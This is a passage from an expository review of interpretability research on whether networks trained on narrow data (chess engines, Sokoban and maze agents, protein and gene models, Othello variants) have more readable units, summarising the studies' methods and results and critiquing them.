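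King safety may be part of the missing share. The handwritten king-safety term contributed only 0.019 to predicting the network's score, compared with 0.086 for the handwritten evaluation, and the probes recovered it poorly. But when the researchers inspected positions where the two evaluations strongly disagreed, the network was generally better at evaluating attacks on the king. It also detected forks and promotion threats without searching ahead. The network probably evaluates king safety differently from the handwritten term, so a probe for that term misses it.

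As with AlphaZero, the list of concepts is too short to show whether they are in superposition, because it has only a few dozen concepts and the layer has 1,024 units per king. The probes also combined activations from the whole layer, so they reveal little about single units.

### Pictures of single units

Informal evidence about single units comes from images of their weights that Shawn posted in *Visualization of a NNUE*, a 2024 thread on the TalkChess forum. The images show 1,024 small chessboards, one for each unit in the first layer. In the first image, the colour of a square shows how strongly a white bishop there affects the unit, and other images do the same for pawns, knights, rooks and queens. The network may not have been Stockfish's own, because one image reverses the colours for units with negative output weights, which suggests a simpler network whose first layer feeds directly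 into the output.

Such images show which squares raise or lower a unit's sum for one type of piece, but not what the unit responds to in real positions, where up to 30 pieces contribute and clipping hides part of the result. A unit with strong weights for a bishop on a long diagonal and for a pawn on g7 could be detecting two unrelated things, or a single threat along the diagonal to the king. Shawn had earlier written code to display particular positions, but removed it because the results were "underwhelming".

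A more informative test would record each unit's activation in thousands of positions and score it against properties of the board state, as researchers have done for Othello-GPT. Neither the images nor the probing study does this. The first layer would be a convenient place to start, because its inputs are labelled and researchers can trace each unit's sum exactly to the pieces on the board.

### How the design shapes the units

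The first layer can be wide without slowing the engine much because each move changes only a few of its inputs. The engine has to calculate the later layers in full for every position, so developers keep them tiny. In the August 2021 design, 2,048 first-layer values feed eight units. Developers found that cutting that second layer from 16 units to eight hardly weakened play. The eight units may pack many features together, or the score may depend on only a few quantities by that stage, and playing strength alone can't show which explanation is right.

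Clipping also affects how easily features can share a unit. If a unit's sum is 150 in one position and 200 in another, its output is 127 in both. A ReLU removes only negative interference, while the upper limit also removes positive interference once a feature has pushed the unit to its maximum. Clipping therefore suits units that act as switches, but if two unrelated features can each push the same unit to 127, the next layer can distinguish them only through other units.

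About half of the first layer's outputs may be zero in a typical position. Stockfish saves time by skipping blocks of zeros when it computes the next layer (Next Chess Move, *Use block sparse input for the first layer*). A network update in August 2026 lowered "sparsity" from over 60% to about 50–52% and slowed the engine (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*, 2026). The update does not define "sparsity", but the slowdown suggests that it means the share of these outputs that are zero, since fewer zeros would leave the engine less to skip.

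If so, the units are active far more often than the individual inputs, but that does not show that they are polysemantic. A unit that responded to any of 14 unrelated inputs, each active 4.7% of the time, would be active in about half of positions. So would a unit with one graded meaning, such as whether the player to move has more space than usual.

Stockfish 14.1 also selects part of its network by the number of pieces on the board. All positions share the first layer, but there are eight separate sets of later layers, and the engine uses only one set for each position. A unit in the endgame set therefore does not need to represent anything about the opening. This removes one reason for a unit to have several meanings, but it also separates features that could have shared a unit without interfering. The features left within each set are more likely to be active together, so it is harder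 for them to share units without interference.

The network uses the same first layer for every piece count. A unit in that layer could respond to an exposed king in the opening and an advanced pawn in the endgame, and each set of later layers could give it different weights. The unit would look polysemantic when averaged over all positions, even if it had only one meaning in each phase of the game. Researchers would therefore need to score and ablate each unit separately in each of the eight piece-count ranges.

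## Puzzle-solving agents and biology models

A network that only scores chess positions may have to represent hundreds of piece placements, and other specialist networks can have far fewer or far more things to represent. An agent that solves grid puzzles needs only a few kinds of fact about each square, and researchers can interpret many of its units directly. A protein model also trains on a single domain, but that domain contains a very large number of rare patterns, and few of the model's units match a known pattern.

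### A channel for each direction

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for the results of its actions instead of from examples of correct moves.

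The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small set of weights at every square. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels, each with one number per square. A channel is like a neuron copied to all 100 squares, where every copy has the same weights but takes a different neighbourhood as input. The network has three layers of 32 channels, or 96 channels in total, and runs the layers three times before each move. It is also recurrent, so it carries the channels' values from one move to the next and can use them to store a plan.

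Linear probes showed that the agent plans internally. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would later leave each square, and it identified over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also found evidence of internal planning in an agent of this type.

The probes turned out to be unnecessary. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that single channels already contain the plan. In one channel, for example, a strong value on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye and sorted them into groups:

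| Group | Channels | What the values mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and in some cases boxes or the agent |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
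| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

In the first four groups, 46 channels have a fairly simple meaning. The combined channels are harder to classify, since "something will move through here" could be one feature or several. Similar channels also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts. An automatic method found 28 to 36 channels in these networks that predicted box or agent moves in a particular direction, compared with 38 in the original.

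### Testing the labels

To test whether the network uses these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited them to try to change the agent's next action. Across 10,000 moves, this succeeded at least 98.9% of the time with the next-action channels and 86.3% with the box-movement channels. It succeeded only 53.2% of the time with the agent-movement channels, partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The earlier probes had succeeded 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the agent, so editing the channels changed behaviour more reliably than using directions fitted to all the activations.

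A second test erased what chosen channels carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 box, agent and combined channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the 59. This is good evidence that the 59 channels hold most of the plan. It shows little about the 21 unlabelled channels among the other 37, because the test erased them together with 16 labelled ones and left intact anything they compute within a single step.

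Even the labelled channels are only partly explained. The researchers tried to predict each channel's values from a weighted sum of 17 yes-or-no facts about such things as where the boxes are and which way they will move. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real values for box-movement channels, which accounts for less than half of the variation, and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because such facts cannot capture a plan that builds up gradually or one that the network evaluates and rejects. They also cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

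### Room to spare

The network has 20 box-movement channels for only four directions. One reason is that information moves one square per convolution, so copies in several layers let a plan spread further before each move. Another is that two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A short-term channel can then represent the first push while a long-term channel stores the second.

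A rough count suggests that each layer's 32 channels could represent the features without superposition. There are four directions for boxes and four for the agent, each with a short-term and a long-term version, which makes 16 features per square. Four next actions and about four kinds of object bring the total to about 24. This count leaves out whatever the unlabelled channels represent, but a network short of space would be unlikely to have so many near-copies.

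Some channels have two uses. One has positive values on unsolved targets and boxes and negative values on solved targets. Another marks the agent's position on the first of the three runs before a move, then signals "move left" on the last. The researchers' informal notes describe a third that marks future paths on open squares, while its values on the outer walls rise steadily as the level goes on.

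In each case the two uses hardly conflict, because they apply to different squares or different moments, or because a target cannot be both solved and unsolved. The toy autoencoder also paired features that were never active together, and these channels show that such sharing can be easy to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders against channels

If the channels mixed many features together, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should separate them. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained SAEs on the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, with dictionaries of 512 to 2,048 entries. Every interpretable feature they found already had its own channel, or one end of a channel's range.

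The channels were usually as accurate as the SAE features or better. For target squares, the best channel had an F1 of 97.8% and the best SAE feature 98.0%. For unsolved boxes and targets, the best channel had 92.8% and the best SAE feature 90.7%. For the agent's next move, the channels' F1 was higher by 5.9 percentage points on average, and by as much as 8.9 for moves to the left. A linear probe using all the channels did about as well as single channels, which is further evidence that the information was not spread across many channels.

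The Sokoban result is the opposite of what Bricken and colleagues found in their small language model, where dictionary features were far more readable than neurons. But the comparison covers only seven concepts, and the researchers selected their SAEs partly by looking for interpretable features. A dictionary could also contain features nobody recognised, including some from the 21 unlabelled channels.

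### Eleven channels for a piece of cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a larger, 3.5-million-parameter convolutional agent that Langosco and others had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

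A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly represent the cheese's location, but they also carry something else that affects behaviour less.

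The researchers could also steer the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. The average probability of each step on the direct route to a chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also encode its location.

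As in Sokoban, the network represents one fact many times. But the 11 channels are only 9% of the layer, and the study searched for channels that track cheese. It shows that some channels in this network are readable and affect its behavior, but not what the other 117 represent or how many features share them.

### One domain with thousands of rare concepts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types. Protein language models learn by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. They have a much smaller vocabulary than a chess network that reads moves, but the useful patterns to learn include binding sites, structural shapes and the signatures of many protein families.

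Most of these patterns are rare. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used a test set of 25,000 proteins, of which 45 (about 0.18%) contained a tyrosine recombinase domain, a section that cuts and rejoins DNA. One of the paper's SAE features fired on just two amino acids in each of those domains. Such features also seldom occur together, because a protein with one specialised function usually lacks most others. Toy autoencoders pack features most readily under these conditions.

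The model that Simon and Zou studied, ESM-2-8M, is small, with eight million parameters, six layers and 320 numbers for each amino acid. They trained SAEs with 10,240 entries on every layer, then compared the entries with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have annotated. A unit counted as a match if its F1 for some concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. The best results for any layer were:

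| | The model's own units | SAE features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Units that matched a concept | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share of units | 14% | 25% |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, none of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds responded to particular amino acids. The original SAEs were therefore finding something the model had learned, and the model uses at least some of it. Three features respond to the amino acid glycine when it appears at every third position. Increasing their activation at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later.

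### How strong the protein evidence is

Simon and Zou conclude that protein models represent most concepts in superposition. The gap between 46 units in the layer and 2,548 in the dictionary overstates the support for this, because much of it comes from the dictionary having 32 times as many units as the layer. As a share of all units, the figures are 14% for the layer and 25% for the dictionary.

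Counting distinct concepts is a fairer comparison, and the SAE still leads by a wide margin. But the layer has 320 dimensions, so each of the SAE's 143 concepts could have had its own. The 2,548 features average about 18 per concept, so many must be finer versions of the same concept. Some of these versions are informative. Three features in one group all responded to the part of a kinase (a common type of enzyme) that binds other molecules, but each fired at a slightly different place within it.

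The comparison is also biased against the model's own units. Simon and Zou use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the residual stream, which could appear to mix features even if all the features were perpendicular. Their scoring also counts a coordinate as "on" only when its value is high, so it would miss one that marks a concept with strongly negative values, as the Sokoban channel does for solved targets. Scoring the MLP neurons on both positive and negative values would better test whether single neurons are polysemantic.

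Superposition is still likely in this model. If only about 3% of the dictionary's entries were distinct features of the model, it would have more than 320 features. A quarter of the entries matched a known concept in the best layer, and many of the rest also had consistent patterns.

Results from larger models also suggest that the small one had too little capacity. A later version of *InterPLM* found substantially more interpretable concepts in an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters. *Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Interpret Protein Structure Prediction*, by Yang, Yang and Parsan, found more in a three-billion-parameter model than in smaller ones. If the small model had already represented every useful concept in its domain, extra size should have added few.

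### Genes spelled out as text

Another kind of biology model takes the activity of genes in a single cell as input. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, studied a version of cell2sentence with 410 million parameters. It receives a list of the cell's gene names, ordered mainly by how active the genes are, and predicts the cell's type. For each MLP layer, the researchers trained a transcoder with 8,192 entries.

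The transcoders were poor substitutes for the MLP layers. Replacing all the layers with transcoders raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the layers raised it to 12.67. The transcoders avoided about 79% of the increase caused by removing the layers, but the probability of the correct next token was typically about 8.6 times lower than in the original model.

Hosokawa and colleagues tested whether the features were readable by picking 20 at random from those active often enough in one layer. Seven responded consistently to a particular gene or gene family. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. The judgements were also somewhat inconsistent. A feature for the "X" in YBX1 and YBX3 counted as readable, but one for the "OCK" in ROCK1 and ROCK2 did not, although the genes in each pair are closely related.

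Many of the other features responded to fragments of names, such as the "20" in ZBTB20 or a final "2" in any gene name. The model splits gene names the way a language model splits words, so it has to represent spelling as well as biology. A model of a narrow subject can therefore have extra features because of how its input is written. This model also trained on abstracts of biology papers, so its data were broader than gene activity. Hosokawa and colleagues did not rate its neurons, so the study cannot show whether the transcoder's features are cleaner than the neurons.

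### Why the agents are easier to read

The puzzle agents and the biology models differ in several ways at once:

| | Sokoban agent | Maze agent | ESM-2-8M | cell2sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1.29 million | 3.5 million | 8 million | 410 million |
| Numbers per position in the layer studied | 32 | 128 | 320 | 1,024 |
| Main things to represent | Objects and moves | Walls, cheese and routes | Protein families, shapes and sites | Genes and cell types |
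| Units judged | All 96 channels | 128 channels in one layer | All coordinates and SAE features | 20 transcoder features |
| Test of readability | Visual inspection, then editing | Visual inspection, then editing | F1 above 0.5 for a known concept | Consistent response to a gene or gene family |

The protein model has ten times as many numbers per position as the Sokoban agent, but far more than ten times as many concepts to represent. This higher ratio of concepts to numbers is the most plausible reason its units are not readable while the Sokoban agent's are.

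How often features are active probably matters less. A typical Sokoban level takes 30 moves to solve, and the playable area has 64 squares, so the agent's route covers at most 47% of them, or about 12% for each direction. That is well below the one-third threshold for packing two independent on/off features. The Sokoban agent could have packed its directions together, but it had enough channels to keep them separate.

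The agents' architecture also helps. With convolution, a network can represent "a box will move right from here" with one feature instead of 100. The Sokoban network also applies its nonlinear functions to each channel separately, which makes features more likely to line up with channels. The coordinates that Simon and Zou scored don't have this advantage.

The labelling standards also differed. Researchers could label a Sokoban channel if they saw any pattern in it, but a protein unit had to match an existing database entry. None of these studies used blind ratings like those chess players gave Leela's neurons. Applying the Sokoban standard to ESM-2's coordinates might reveal recognisable patterns in more than 46 of them.

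### Features without a name

Matching units against a catalogue can only find concepts that someone has already recorded. Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for less than 20% of InterPLM's features across all layers. To describe the others, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated each of 1,200 features. The model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate that feature. The median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Descriptions can therefore capture what activates many of the unlabelled features, although the test left out features that strongly activated on too few proteins.

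Known concepts can also be missing from the catalogue. One feature that responds to a short pattern called the Nudix box fired strongly on a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot. The scoring would have counted this as a mistake, although another database, InterPro, lists the pattern in that protein.

As of 2025, the main database of short functional protein patterns in complex organisms had only about 350 entries, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Biologists add entries slowly because they have to find protein regions with the same function and then align them. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) found SAE features that helped predict protein properties but had no known function. They suggest that some of these features may reflect unidentified biological mechanisms.

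A catalogue therefore undercounts the different concepts a network represents, even though feature splitting increases the number of dictionary entries that match each concept. It can also make single neurons look worse than they are, because a neuron with one clear meaning that is missing from the catalogue scores no better than a neuron that mixes several meanings.

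## Experiments that change how varied the training data is

Comparing the Sokoban agent with the protein model can't isolate the effect of narrow data, because the two differ in too many other ways. A better test is to train the same architecture on different data. Several experiments do this, but most of them don't measure the number of features.

### Several games in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on Othello and three altered versions of the game. Every network had eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, like Othello-GPT. The altered games were:

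- NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. If the line has three discs, the middle one keeps its colour.
- DelFlank, in which players can move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour.
- Iago, which has Othello's rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

Chawla and colleagues trained single-game networks on 20 million games and mixed networks on 40 million, with 20 million from each of two games. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. In the mixed networks, they trained separate linear probes for each game, then measured the cosine similarity between the two games' directions for the same fact, such as "C3 is mine".

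| Game mixed with Othello | Similarity of matching directions | Similarity after the best rotation | Othello score, alone → mixed | Other game's score, alone → mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NoMidFlip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Slightly higher | 0.995 → 0.991 | 0.988 → 0.983 |
| DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers | 0.995 → 0.992 | 0.997 → 0.995 |
| Iago | About 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.995 → 0.992 | 0.994 → 0.991 |

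Random directions scored 0.03 before rotation and 0.68 after it. Othello and NoMidFlip therefore share most of their board directions, and Othello and DelFlank share them in part. The network also uses the shared directions. Editing the board with one game's directions changed the predictions for the other game almost as well as editing it with that game's own directions.

The Iago directions are no more similar to the matching Othello directions than expected by chance, but a single rotation lines up the two sets. The two games could still use the same part of the residual stream, because the direction for "C3 is mine" in Othello could stand for "F5 is mine" in Iago. Comparing the whole spaces that the two sets of directions span would show whether they do.

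Representing one board takes 124 directions, so two separate boards would take 248, less than half of the available width. A shortage of dimensions therefore cannot explain why the network shared directions between games. A simpler explanation is that most of the same computation works for both.

The network represented the games differently where their rules differed. By the last layer, the probability that a square's contents differed between Othello and NoMidFlip explained 95% of the variation in how much the square's directions differed between the two games. An MLP layer in the middle of the network marked the squares where the games differed, and an attention head in the next layer passed on information about which game was being played. Adding a second game therefore added some features, but far fewer than a complete second set of board features.

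Othello and DelFlank gave a different result. Of 20 million DelFlank games, only about 19,500 are still legal in Othello at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On sequences legal in both games, probes read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only about 67%. The network had mostly stopped tracking a second board that it almost never needed, much as the toy autoencoder drops features too rare to be worth storing.

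Mixing lowered the scores by only about half a percent. The true drop could be larger, because the mixed networks trained for longer, on twice as many games in total. It could also be smaller, because Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once. They tested only equal mixtures of two games and trained no sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so the study shows how features are shared but not how many there are.

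### When one kind of data is scarce

In MetaOthello, both games were equally common. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead varied how much of the data came from one source. The data came from three cyclic Markov chains, simple processes in which each symbol determines the next. Each chain could produce four sequences, and the researchers treated each of the 12 sequences as a feature. The network was a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of only four dimensions.

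They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature, ignoring sign:

*E*ᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Here *v*ᵢ is the unit-length direction for feature *i*. With 12 directions in four dimensions, some pair must have an overlap of at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. The actual networks were more crowded, with a typical entanglement of about 0.8, which corresponds to directions 37 degrees apart.

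When one chain supplied little data, its features were more entangled than those of the other chains. As the researchers added data from that chain, its features became less entangled, moving towards the average. The width and the number of features stayed the same, so the change came from how often the features appeared in training.

This result suggests that narrower data does not always give cleaner features. Narrowing a dataset removes some features completely, which leaves more room for the rest. But it can also make other features rarer, and the network may represent those less cleanly. For instance, a chess dataset restricted to one opening would still contain some endgames, but fewer of each kind.

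Too little training, rather than too little space, may explain the overlap, as it did in the control network that Bal trained for longer. Training Li and colleagues' networks for longer on the same mixture would help separate the two explanations. Each input contains only one sequence, so two of these features are never active together, and their overlap may do little harm.

Li and colleagues then tested a more realistic case by training versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Each version saw the same amount of filtered web text, plus a different amount of posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the data. Probes on the model trained with the most forum posts detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, than probes on the model trained with none. This fits the toy result but is indirect evidence, because the model could have learned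 more about toxicity without its features overlapping less.

### More patterns than neurons

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) varied the number of patterns in the data over a much wider range. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by between 4 and 2,048 random Markov chains, each with ten symbols. Each chain has ten lists of probabilities, one for each symbol, giving the chances of what comes next. The final MLP layer had 256 neurons, which is more than the 40 lists in four chains but fewer than the 640 lists in 64 chains or the 20,480 in 2,048 chains.

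To see whether single neurons had memorised these lists, the researchers converted each neuron's output weights into a prediction and found the neuron whose prediction best matched each list. They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. An untrained network had an average mismatch of 0.34.

| Chains in training | Lists to learn | Mismatch for chains in training | Mismatch for new chains |
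| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 640 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 20,480 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

With four chains, single neurons closely matched particular lists, and activity was concentrated in a few neurons. As the number of chains grew, activity spread over more neurons, and Park and colleagues had to combine more of them to reproduce a list. They compare this to superposition.

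The comparison is most convincing for 64 chains. At the end of training, the 64-chain network still relied on chains it had memorised, even though there were more lists than neurons. The 2,048-chain network instead counted which symbols followed which in the current sequence and predicted from those counts, so it did not need features for individual chains. It may have had fewer features than the 64-chain network even though its activity was more spread out. Measuring effective features in both networks would test this.

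The architecture was the same throughout, so the variety of the data caused the change in neuron activity. But the variety of the data affected both the algorithm and the number of patterns, and the study did not measure how much each contributed to the change in activity.

When a layer is wide, varied data does not always produce mixed neurons. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026), networks with 4,096 neurons learned from data in 25 clusters, each with a different input variable that determined the answer. The researchers called a neuron specialised if its weights closely matched a single cluster, and monosemantic if that cluster also accounted for more than half of its activity, measured as average squared activation.

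With an ordinary ReLU, 16% of the active neurons were specialised and two-thirds of those were monosemantic, or about 10% of all active neurons. With ReGLU, which multiplies a ReLU by a second weighted sum, about 42% of active neurons were monosemantic. The data and width were the same, so changing the nonlinear function alone made monosemantic neurons about four times as common. A comparison between a narrow network and a broad one must therefore also use the same nonlinear function in both.

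### Small datasets and memorised examples

Specialist datasets are often small as well as narrow. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) examines how dataset size affects the 2022 toy autoencoder, which had previously been trained on unlimited data. This version had 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature was active in one example in 1,000, so a typical example had about ten active features. The researchers rescaled every example to the same length and varied only the number of training examples.

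With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the network's representations of the examples formed a regular polygon. With ten examples, each representation pointed in its own direction around a circle and took up a fifth of a dimension. The network had stored individual data points in superposition instead of general features. A single data point is ideal for superposition because it is as rare as a feature can be and never appears together with another.

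With about 5,000 examples or more, the network stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. With intermediate numbers of examples, the arrangement was hard to interpret and the error on new examples rose before falling again, a pattern called double descent.

Adam Jermyn replicated the experiment and looked for what determines when general features appear. Changing the penalty on large weights made no difference, but changing how common the features were did. Networks began to learn general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the dataset, though this rule was less exact in networks with more hidden dimensions. In Jermyn's copy of the main experiment, networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the difference.

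In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn used features that were ten times as common, and the change came after a tenth as many examples, as Jermyn's rule predicts. The change also occurred in an MLP and with cross-entropy loss. The evidence from larger feed-forward networks is less clear. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) applied similar measures to networks trained on 100 or 20,000 examples. In one comparison, a few well-separated features appeared only with the larger dataset, but in another, a similar pattern appeared in shuffled data.

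These results make it important to distinguish narrow data from small data. Othello-GPT's data are very narrow, but they include 20 million games, so most useful features appear far more than ten times. The protein domain that Simon and Zou found in 0.18% of their test proteins would appear about ten times in a dataset of 5,600 proteins. It would appear only about twice in a dataset of 1,000, and a network trained on that dataset might memorise those two proteins without learning the domain.

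A network trained on too few examples can therefore have polysemantic neurons even if its subject involves few concepts. Searching it for those concepts would give misleading results, because each neuron might respond to a mixture of memorised examples. One check is to compare SAE activations on training examples and new ones. An entry for a general feature should activate on both, while an entry for a memorised example should rarely activate on anything new.

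Repeated examples can cause the same problem in a large dataset. In one of Jermyn's tests, a single example appeared five times among 30,000, and the network stored it in place of one of the five general features. Chess datasets contain many repeated positions, since thousands of games start with the same moves. A chess network might memorise some common openings while learning general features for the rest of the game.

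### Sending inputs to specialised parts

Parts of a network can receive narrow data even when the whole dataset is broad. In a mixture of experts, a common design for large language models, a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Stockfish similarly selects its later layers by the number of pieces on the board, but it uses a fixed rule instead of a learned router.

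Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, made each expert a small copy of the toy autoencoder. In their main comparison, every network trained on the same kind of data, with 100 equally important features, and had 20 hidden dimensions in total. An ordinary network used all 20 dimensions for every input, while the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

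The ordinary network had the most superposition, measured as the number of features stored per dimension. The networks with experts stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and the number fell as the researchers added experts. However, part of this trend may come from the formula:

features per dimension = (1/*k*) Σₑ *p*ₑ ‖*W*ᵉ‖² / *m*

Here *m* is the number of dimensions in each expert, *k* is the number of experts that process each input, and ‖*W*ᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in expert *e*. Chaudhari and colleagues describe *p*ₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert, which adds up to *k* across experts, and as the expert's average share of the output, which adds up to 1. If they used the shares, dividing by *k* makes superposition look half as large as it is in the 10-expert network, where *k* is 2, and a fifth as large in the 20-expert network, where *k* is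 5. The comparison with four experts is safer, because only one of them processes each input.

The networks with experts had less superposition but reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the ordinary network at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. In a smaller example with 20 features and six dimensions, the ordinary network stored ten features and a network with three experts stored eight, so some of the reduction in superposition came from storing fewer features.

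The router also made some features more common within an expert. In a separate set of networks, with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, an expert that represented exactly one feature cleanly received 9.6% of all inputs on average, but 17.9% of those containing that feature. The feature was about 1.9 times as common in the expert's inputs as in the whole dataset. This agrees with the toy autoencoder, in which more common features get a larger share of a dimension. The router's starting weights also mattered. In smaller networks with four experts, the researchers set these weights to send one particular feature to each expert, and each expert learned to represent its feature cleanly.

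The main comparison kept the data and total width fixed, but it reduced both the width available to each input and the range of inputs each expert received. A useful control would assign inputs at random to experts of the same size. If superposition fell by the same amount, the narrower range of inputs would not be the cause.

### Narrow data for the dictionary

Researchers can also leave a network unchanged and narrow the data they use to study it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2, a family of language models, using only medical questions and answers. At similar dictionary sizes and sparsity, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than those in GemmaScope, a public collection trained on general text.

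They also found more specific features. For example, one responded to infectious mononucleosis, while some of the GemmaScope features active on medical text responded to words such as "often". The test of how well descriptions predicted the features used a medical dictionary twice as large as the general one, so that comparison is less equal. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) took a similar approach and trained a general SAE further on text about one subject to find concepts that are rare elsewhere.

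The medical SAEs did better even though Gemma-2 had the same weights, width and features throughout. Medical text uses only some of the model's features, so an SAE of fixed size can cover a larger share of those. This does not mean those features overlap less, because a disease feature could share dimensions with a recipe feature that would rarely be active in the SAE's medical training text.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured how much a dictionary depends on its training text. They trained SAEs on five collections of text, using the same two embedding models, which turn text into vectors. Between 26% and 59% of the features in one dictionary also appeared in another trained on different text. For principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, the overlap was usually 0% and never more than 15%.

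Peng and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If a model has a fixed set of sparse features, a well-trained dictionary should first find the features that are most common in its training data. Two networks could therefore appear to have different features only because researchers trained their dictionaries on different inputs.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained one architecture on nested datasets and counted the features with matched dictionaries. One of the closest is *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026), which trained SAEs on an image model at many stages of its training. It found that dataset size had little effect on most measures of how features moved between layers. However, it varied the amount of data, which is different from varying its diversity.

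MetaOthello would be a good starting point. Researchers could train one network on Othello alone, another on Othello and NoMidFlip, and a third on those two and DelFlank. They would need to run the series twice, once with the total number of games fixed and once with the number of Othello games fixed. In the first version, each added variant leaves fewer Othello games to train on, and the Othello features may become less clean for that reason alone. The second version avoids this but increases the total amount of training.

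The dictionaries should have the same size and sparsity and train on activations from the same Othello games, since otherwise they would tend to find different features. Finding the features that the other games add would require more dictionaries trained on those games. Shi and colleagues also point out that "how many features" can mean the number a layer can represent, the number a decoder can read at once, or the number the network can compute, so the researchers would have to choose which to count.

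Counting features may be more practical than feature splitting suggests. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries with about 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Some broad features that split in medium-sized dictionaries also returned in the largest ones. Counting only features that persist across sizes and random starts would make the count depend less on the chosen dictionary size.

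The experiment would also need networks of several widths. At 512 dimensions, even two separate boards fit with dimensions left over, so adding games might have little effect. Testing residual streams narrower than 124 dimensions would show whether variety matters more when even one board does not fit without overlap.
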